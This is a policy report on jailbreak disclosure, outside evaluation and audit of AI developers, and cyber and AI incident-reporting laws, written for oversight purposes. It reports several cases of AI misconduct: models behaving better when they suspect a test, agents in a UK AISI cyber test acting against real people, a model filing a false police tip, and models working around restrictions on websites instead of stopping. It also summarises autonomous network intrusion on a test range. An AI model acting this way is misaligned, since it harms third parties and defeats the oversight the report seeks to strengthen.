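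Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies avoid recording reports because a record could help someone sue them for negligence, but they offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's silence. They have better support for their complaint that developers grade reports by unpublished rules, since Anthropic says it relies on an internal rubric and its own discretion. They want an independent body to receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard, tell all affected companies and the government under a limited embargo, and pay finders from a fund the companies pay for. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and so knows these channels well but also has a professional interest in how they work.

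### Publishing flaws that nobody can fully fix

A disclosure deadline for software depends on the vendor being able to fix the flaw. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak still works after the developer has done all it can, publishing it could help people misuse the model for as long as the model is in use. The problem is worse for downloadable models, because the developer can't update copies people already have.

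The risk of helping people misuse AI systems is a strong objection to publishing some methods, but it doesn't apply to most AI flaws. Someone who wants to misuse a system gains little from learning that a chatbot gives wrong doses or that a hiring tool is biased, while patients and job applicants gain a lot. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and a few other severe weaknesses, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

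Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific, feasible technical fix. Read strictly, this would exclude dangerous flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about privately. The harm a flaw could cause is a better test than whether a fix exists.

Secrecy has limited value even for dangerous jailbreaks, because other people can find them. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A government or hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know that the model's safeguards fail, and the developer has little reason to tell them.

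Finders can often meet that need without publishing the method. They could report the affected models, the kind of harm, the failure rate, and the date they told the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but allow a general account after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also publish a hash of the full report, as Anthropic does.

Attackers can learn where to look from even a general account of a flaw, so the finder and the developer should agree on its wording when the harm could be catastrophic. Readers can't check a claim without seeing the method, but a neutral body such as CERT/CC could repeat the test privately and publish how often the flaw occurred.

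## Outside evaluation and audit of AI developers

A flaw report describes one failure in one system. A hospital choosing a model, or a government assessing its risks, also wants to know how much damage the model could do, how well the developer's defences hold up, and whether the company keeps its safety promises. People often call all of this work "review" or "auditing", but a good result on one of these questions is little evidence about the others.

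### Capability tests, attack tests and audits

| | Question | Access the reviewer needs | Result | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What could the model do, for a criminal or on its own? | A version with its safeguards switched off | Success rates on set tasks | Government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms |
| Attack testing | Can someone get past the safeguards or break into the company? | The product as customers use it, and permission to attack it or the company's network | Working attacks and the effort each one took | Government institutes, security firms and bounty hunters |
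| Audit | Does the company keep its own safety commitments? | Internal records, systems and staff | A signed opinion that lists any exceptions | Very few so far |

Companies' own figures usually cover only part of what outside evaluators and auditors examine. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure safeguards. A capability evaluator switches the safeguards off to learn what someone could do after getting past them or stealing the model. Only an audit would reveal whether a company with excellent safeguards was breaking a promise to test each model before its own staff use it.

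A reviewer's findings depend on the access the developer provides. With an ordinary account, a reviewer sees only the model's answers. A developer can also share the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model suspected a test and behaved better because of it. A reviewer with access to the model's weights can train it further to see whether it has been hiding an ability. To learn how the company makes decisions, the reviewer also needs documents and interviews.

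*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how far to trust an audit. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of the most capable models and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones.

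Brundage and colleagues also want an audit finding to expire automatically when the facts behind it change. Automatic expiry is more urgent for AI than for voting machines because a developer may alter a model or its filters within days of the audit.

### The evaluation bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body set up in 2023, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. It tests models before and after release, and some of its work also covers safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one of these evaluations.

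The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, tests models for national security risks before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CPO Magazine lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had signed one before June 2026. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) calls CAISI "a bit player" and its British equivalent far larger and more powerful.

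METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete alone. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals. Commercial firms do similar work under contract. One of them, Irregular, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

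The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how audits should be done. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't be the judges of their own work (Fortune, 2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

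| Body | Main source of money | How it gets access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | Voluntary agreements | AISI, within those agreements |
| CAISI | US government | Voluntary agreements | The government, within those agreements |
| METR | Donations, with no fees from developers for evaluations | Negotiated each time | METR, usually after the developer has checked for secrets |
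| Apollo Research | Grants and contracts | Negotiated each time | Depends on the agreement |
| AVERI | Donations | Its research on auditing needs little | AVERI |
| Commercial firms | Usually the developer | The contract | Usually the client |

None of these bodies can compel a developer to hand over a model. An evaluator that offends a developer may therefore not get access to the developer's next model, even if the evaluator takes no money from the company.

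### The Zero Energy test

AISI's best-known result of 2026 came from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier test, The Last Ones, was a weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and planted no weakness in it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through.

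Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of an imaginary research company, with separate areas for office work, computer management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software blocks suspicious programs automatically. The model starts without a login on an attacker's computer that can reach the network. It has to obtain the hash of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows systems in the research area. AISI gave the models this objective and no other help.

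| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, but at 95% confidence the model's true success rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. More importantly, all the runs took place on the same network. A few runs on a second network with different defences would be more informative than another hundred on this one.

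The main limitation of the result is a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI's checks had missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The test therefore shows that the models can take control of a well-defended network once they have a foothold, but not that they can get the foothold. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will test the two starting positions separately next time.

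Other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked fixes released since the start of September, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

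In other ways the test may understate what the models can do, because they had no internet access or human adviser, and a bigger budget or better supporting software might have improved the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further than the test results. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, and expected downloadable models to reach the same level during 2027. This seems reasonable because Haigh's agency sees how badly many real organisations defend themselves, but the judgement is as much about those defences as about the models' abilities.

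AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December, so customers had the model for two weeks before they could read the outside assessment. OpenAI had at least warned them in its report that the model met its highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", and AISI's results support that rating.

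### Voluntary access in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which created Gold Eagle, also invites developers to let the government test models before release. Officials use a classified benchmark to measure a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

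Developers may not really be free to refuse. TechTarget doubts that the arrangement will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts. In June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and a developer that declines to take part knows this could happen again.

Companies that do take part learn little about how officials judge them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for a reply, and that a developer will struggle to challenge a decision based on classified evidence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

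*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the one that runs CERT/CC, do the assessment instead. These centres take no money from the developers, but the defence department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

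On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a broader accord with the White House. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks, from controls on the models themselves to a committee of independent directors, with outside auditors as the third layer. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no formal penalty for breaches. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

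Sanger compares this unfavourably with aviation and medicine, where Boeing can't certify its own aircraft and drug companies can't approve their own drugs. The accord goes beyond the similar 2023 pledge in one respect, because the companies promised to place outside experts in their development teams, with the power to raise the alarm. The value of this promise depends on who picks the experts and whether the company can dismiss them.

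### Legal duties in Europe and Illinois

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also applies to developers that don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, appoint experts to test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain and the United States have no equivalent power to compel a test.

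Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. California and New York also require published frameworks, but they don't require audits.

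The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor signs a report that covers any material departures from the framework, the company's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

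Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work. OpenAI supported the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. One reason may be that it lets companies write their own frameworks. The law firm Akerman compares this to American securities law, under which a company must tell investors the truth but may still sell them a bad investment.

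An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to test every model for a month before release, but can hardly check a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. A company that wants a clean audit therefore has reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, as does one that wants fewer recorded flaws. Publishing the frameworks limits this a little, since customers and journalists can compare them across companies.

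### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in financial audits. The best-known failure of that arrangement is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. This was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the office that handled the account. An AI auditor could depend even more on each client, because so few companies are large enough to need one.

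After Enron collapsed, Congress limited the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Inspections seem to help. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared those in countries that allowed the board's inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Inspection has not made audits reliable, though. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, although they deliberately pick risky ones.

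The most direct evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

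Illinois forbids only audit fees that depend on the result. An auditor who reports a serious failure will still be paid that year, but the developer might not hire that auditor again. A state agency could remove this risk by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors, much as California did when it reviewed its voting machines.

Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between them. They also propose a body like the accounting board to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that might sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the market they recommend. But inspections would make that market harder for bad firms, and evidence from accounting supports the idea.

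### Short access and confidentiality

Evaluators often get a model only shortly before release. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks in 2025, along with some of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about its training. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act outside tests. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

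Developers reply that delaying a release loses them customers to competitors that don't wait. They can address this by giving evaluators earlier versions during training and letting testing continue after release, though a serious finding is much easier to act on before millions of people have the model.

Confidentiality terms can do more damage than a short deadline because readers can't see their effect. METR disclosed that its GPT-5 report needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publication. There is no sign that they removed anything important, but readers can't tell whether a reassuring report omits the worst findings. An evaluator who discloses such terms is more trustworthy than one who doesn't. A better contract would let the developer remove only specified kinds of secrets and require the report to mark each removal.

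In Illinois, even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy of an audit. The company must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could presumably demand it, but they would first need a reason to suspect a problem in the redacted material.

### Missing standards and scarce auditors

AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the accounting rules, written over decades, that financial auditors use to check a company's books. Two competent teams can give the same model different tasks, time and tools, and reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far, so nobody can use the result to rank developers.

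Few people can do this work, and AI companies compete to employ them. The Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence" but otherwise doesn't help a company tell whether an auditor is qualified. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates and joint teams that combine, for instance, an accountancy firm's experience of controls with a laboratory's knowledge of models. Joint teams seem practical because much of an audit is routine checking of whether staff followed a procedure. Accountants could do that while the specialists concentrated on whether the tests were meaningful.

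### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copies a stored model can run it without safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Training methods are valuable trade secrets. Attackers may also learn from detailed evaluation results which safeguards fail. Each extra reviewer adds to the risk of a leak.

Evaluators can cause harm themselves. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

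These dangers justify strict conditions on access but are a poor reason to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. A developer can make reviewers work on its premises and let only a few of them see the most sensitive material. For years, Huawei let British reviewers read its source code in a laboratory it owned. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI tools could summarise documents too sensitive to share, though the auditor would need to know that the company had not influenced the summary.

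The argument for secrecy is also much weaker for many of the facts an audit would check. A thief gains nothing from learning whether the safety committee met before a release, how many days the company spent on testing, or whether a manager overruled the staff who objected.

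## What the reporting laws require

An annual audit may reveal a break-in months after it happened. Reporting laws are meant to alert officials sooner by requiring companies to notify them within hours or days of discovering certain events. Nearly all of these laws cover only attacks or actual harm, so a vendor that discovers a serious flaw nobody has exploited usually doesn't have to tell the government.

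Who must report depends on the law. A company that makes factory controllers reports attacks on its product, a factory reports attacks that disrupt its work, and an AI developer reports certain dangerous events involving its models.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
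| EU NIS2 directive, through national laws | Operators of essential and important services | A significant incident | A national response team or authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| EU DORA regulation, since January 2025 | Banks and other financial firms | A major technology incident | The firm's financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
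| US CIRCIA law, once a final rule takes effect | Many operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | A state oversight office | 72 hours |
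| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Providers of those systems | A serious incident | A national regulator | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

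The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that connects to a device or network. Most of its rules start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and includes products already on the market. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. The maker of a 15-year-old factory controller must therefore report attacks on it, even if the company no longer writes fixes.

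Manufacturers outside Europe have the same duty if they sell there. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the CRA excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it doesn't cover a hospital's infusion pumps. It also generally excludes software that runs only on the supplier's servers, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That leaves out many AI models. But the CRA could cover the servers behind an AI company's phone app, because the app can't work without them.

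A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it on a system without the owner's permission. It must also report a severe incident, such as a break-in that lets an attacker put malicious code into the product's updates. If attackers exploit a flaw in a third-party component, such as open62541, the manufacturer of a finished product containing that component must report the flaw unless the product never runs the faulty code.

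### When the clock starts

The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Mondaq adds that the manufacturer must make this assessment as soon as possible.

Suppose a customer complains on Monday morning, and by noon on Tuesday the manufacturer's engineers are reasonably certain that somebody has attacked the product. The early warning is due by noon on Wednesday and the fuller notification by noon on Friday. The final report is due two weeks after the company releases a fix or, for a severe incident, one month after the notification.

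In the early warning, the manufacturer only has to report that attackers are using a flaw and, if known, which EU countries the product is available in. The notification describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and anything users can do to protect themselves. The final report adds the flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and whatever the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

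Under the CRA, a manufacturer that never produces a fix or mitigation for a flaw never reaches the deadline for its final report. The national response team can ask for an interim report, but the law doesn't specify how often it should ask.

### How a report travels

ENISA opened the reporting platform on the day the duty began. The manufacturer fills in an online form and chooses the national response team that will handle the report, normally the one in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) suggests that most companies will make these decisions at an engineering site, not the head office. A company with no base in the EU chooses by the location of its authorised representative or, failing that, its importer, distributor or users. If it picks the wrong country, it may have to file again.

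ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as the national team, which then forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The teams give market regulators the information they need. One report reaches every relevant country, so a manufacturer doesn't have to file up to 27 separate ones.

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* reports that the first version of the platform has no automatic connection to companies' own systems, so staff have to type in each report. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the platform sets its reminder for the notification 48 hours after the early warning arrives. If a company files its early warning two hours after becoming aware of the problem, the platform will mark the notification as overdue 50 hours after the company became aware,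 although the law allows 72. If the platform is down, the manufacturer has to file later, though it can contact the national team directly in an emergency.

The CRA lets anyone report a flaw or a near miss voluntarily, but ENISA hasn't yet added voluntary reporting to the platform, so independent researchers have to write to a national team instead.

### The Article 16(2) exceptions

Article 16(2) of the CRA lets the first national team delay sending a report to other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. If the concern is the report's content, the team must judge that the security risk of sharing it outweighs the benefit, and that handling restrictions such as the Traffic Light Protocol wouldn't solve the problem. It also needs a specific reason, for example:

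- the manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours
- the report contains enough detail for someone to build an exploit
- the team is already coordinating disclosure between the finder and the manufacturer.

If the promised fix doesn't arrive within 72 hours, the team must share the report. It can also withhold a report from a country's team if it doubts that team can keep it secret, or stop using the platform if somebody has broken into it.

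Keeping details from ENISA is harder. The manufacturer has to state in its 72-hour notification that attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent and high security risk. ENISA then learns only which product is affected and the general nature of the attack until the national team releases the rest. These exceptions reduce the number of officials who know about an unfixed flaw, but the manufacturer must still give the national team the full notification.

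### Telling users, and the penalties

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and in some cases all users, about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell users itself. The manufacturer doesn't have to announce the flaw publicly. ENISA adds it to the European Vulnerability Database only after a fix or mitigation exists and the manufacturer agrees.

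Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €600 million. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks regulators' power to take a product off the market may matter more than the fines.

Lawyers disagree about when enforcement begins. *It's LIVE* describes the duty as enforceable from 11 September 2026, while another article on Mondaq says fines can start only on 11 December 2027. The text of the CRA supports the later date, because it applies the reporting duty early but not the article on penalties. For now, a manufacturer that fails to report is breaking the law but probably can't be fined under it.

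There is little public evidence of how the first months of reporting have gone. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), which covers ENISA's November assessment of cybersecurity in the EU, gives no count of reports. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. On 5 November, after a wave of cyberattacks on refrigeration systems, EU authorities reminded manufacturers of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The authorities may have suspected that some companies weren't reporting, or the reminder may have been routine.

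Fast reporting also doesn't guarantee that systems get fixed quickly. In an ENISA survey that Help Net Security describes, 45% of companies that manage IT for others took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems.

### Why an unexploited flaw is not covered

According to the CRA's preamble, manufacturers should not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing. A manufacturer can therefore fix such a flaw through coordinated disclosure without sending the details to governments. China, by contrast, requires vendors to report flaws to the state whether or not anyone has exploited them.

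None of the PHP2Shell reports that PHP received in August and September 2026 would have triggered reporting under the CRA, because the finders were acting in good faith. It's unclear whether the attempted attack on Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October would have, because an attempt on a decoy may not be reliable evidence of exploitation. After the fix came out and real attacks began, a company selling a product that contained PHP had to report as soon as it was reasonably certain that attackers had exploited the flaw in that product.

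The PHP Foundation probably had no duty to report. It gives its software away, and the CRA treats organisations that support such projects as "open-source software stewards". Stewards will have to report some flaws and incidents from 11 December 2027, but regulators can't fine them. For much of the software that other products depend on, the CRA therefore relies on the companies that build it into their products.

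### Duties on operators

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to organisations that provide services such as electricity, transport and healthcare. They must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. Each country writes the directive into its own law, so who receives the reports and exactly when the deadlines start to run vary by country.

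An operator may have to file several reports about one attack. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers and steal patient records. The hospital reports the disruption under NIS2 and the stolen data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which allows 72 hours. If the criminals got in through a flaw in a commercial firewall, the firewall's manufacturer must report under the CRA. A bank in the same position would follow DORA's shorter deadlines. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for these reports, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that companies would still face different thresholds and deadlines.

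In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena an operator that doesn't report. To encourage openness, the law restricts the use of reports in lawsuits and regulatory action.

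CIRCIA's reporting requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and moved its target to May 2026. The delay matters more for operators with no existing reporting duty than for banks and power companies, which already report some incidents to their own regulators.

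Reports from operators can't replace reports from manufacturers. A hospital whose computers have stopped working may not know which flaw the attacker used, but a manufacturer that hears from several customers can recognise that the same flaw caused all their problems.

### Duties to accept reports

Other rules require organisations to take reports from people who find flaws. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers, since April 2024. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report them can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The rules don't require manufacturers to fix the flaws, and they cover few of the machines in a hospital or power station.

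CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in 2020, requires each US civilian federal agency to publish a disclosure policy that covers all its internet-accessible systems, accept anonymous reports, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. If somebody reports a previously unknown flaw in commercial software that others probably use too, the agency must tell CISA. The directive doesn't bind state or city governments, or the companies that supply the software.

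From December 2027, the CRA will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. For vendors that ignore reports, this requirement could matter more than the 24-hour deadline because it applies before any attack.

### Incident rules for AI

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

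- someone gains unauthorised access to a stored model, alters it or steals it, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

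A catastrophic risk here is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone gets hurt. The theft of a model becomes reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which seems too late because the developer can't take the copy back.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including its definition of an incident, so New York will mostly receive reports of the same events sooner.

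The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. Those that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice accept fixed deadlines, from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm.

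Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, were due to start reporting in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The reporting duty depends on those rules because they determine which systems count as high-risk.

None of these laws requires a developer to report a jailbreak just because it works. Even the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak probably wouldn't have counted as an incident under any of the three definitions, because it hadn't harmed anyone.

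### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a wider set of cases in which models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia tip had been marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

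None of the laws above would have required Anthropic to report the tip. The CRA covers attackers who exploit a product and incidents that compromise a product's security, and the tip involved neither. NIS2 applies to services in Europe. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would probably cover a city as large as Philadelphia, but one spam message isn't a substantial cyber incident. The duty to report would also have fallen on the city, which didn't know that an AI model had sent the tip.

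SB 53 was already in force, but it's unclear whether a model as small as Haiku 4.5 passes the computing threshold. Even if it does, the law wouldn't have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and misled the police, not Anthropic. RAISE wouldn't require one either. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came closer to covering the tip, because it listed a model acting on its own without a user's request. But it also required evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which a single false tip doesn't provide.

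If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, California's definition still wouldn't have covered the case unless someone was injured or killed. In Europe, a similar arrest might count as a serious incident if it breached laws protecting fundamental rights.

A law requiring companies to notify the owner of any outside system that their model has wrongly acted on would have covered this case and required little effort, since Anthropic only needed to write to the police. Some delay would have remained, because reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an event, and part of the two months had passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done.

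## The arguments for and against compulsory reporting

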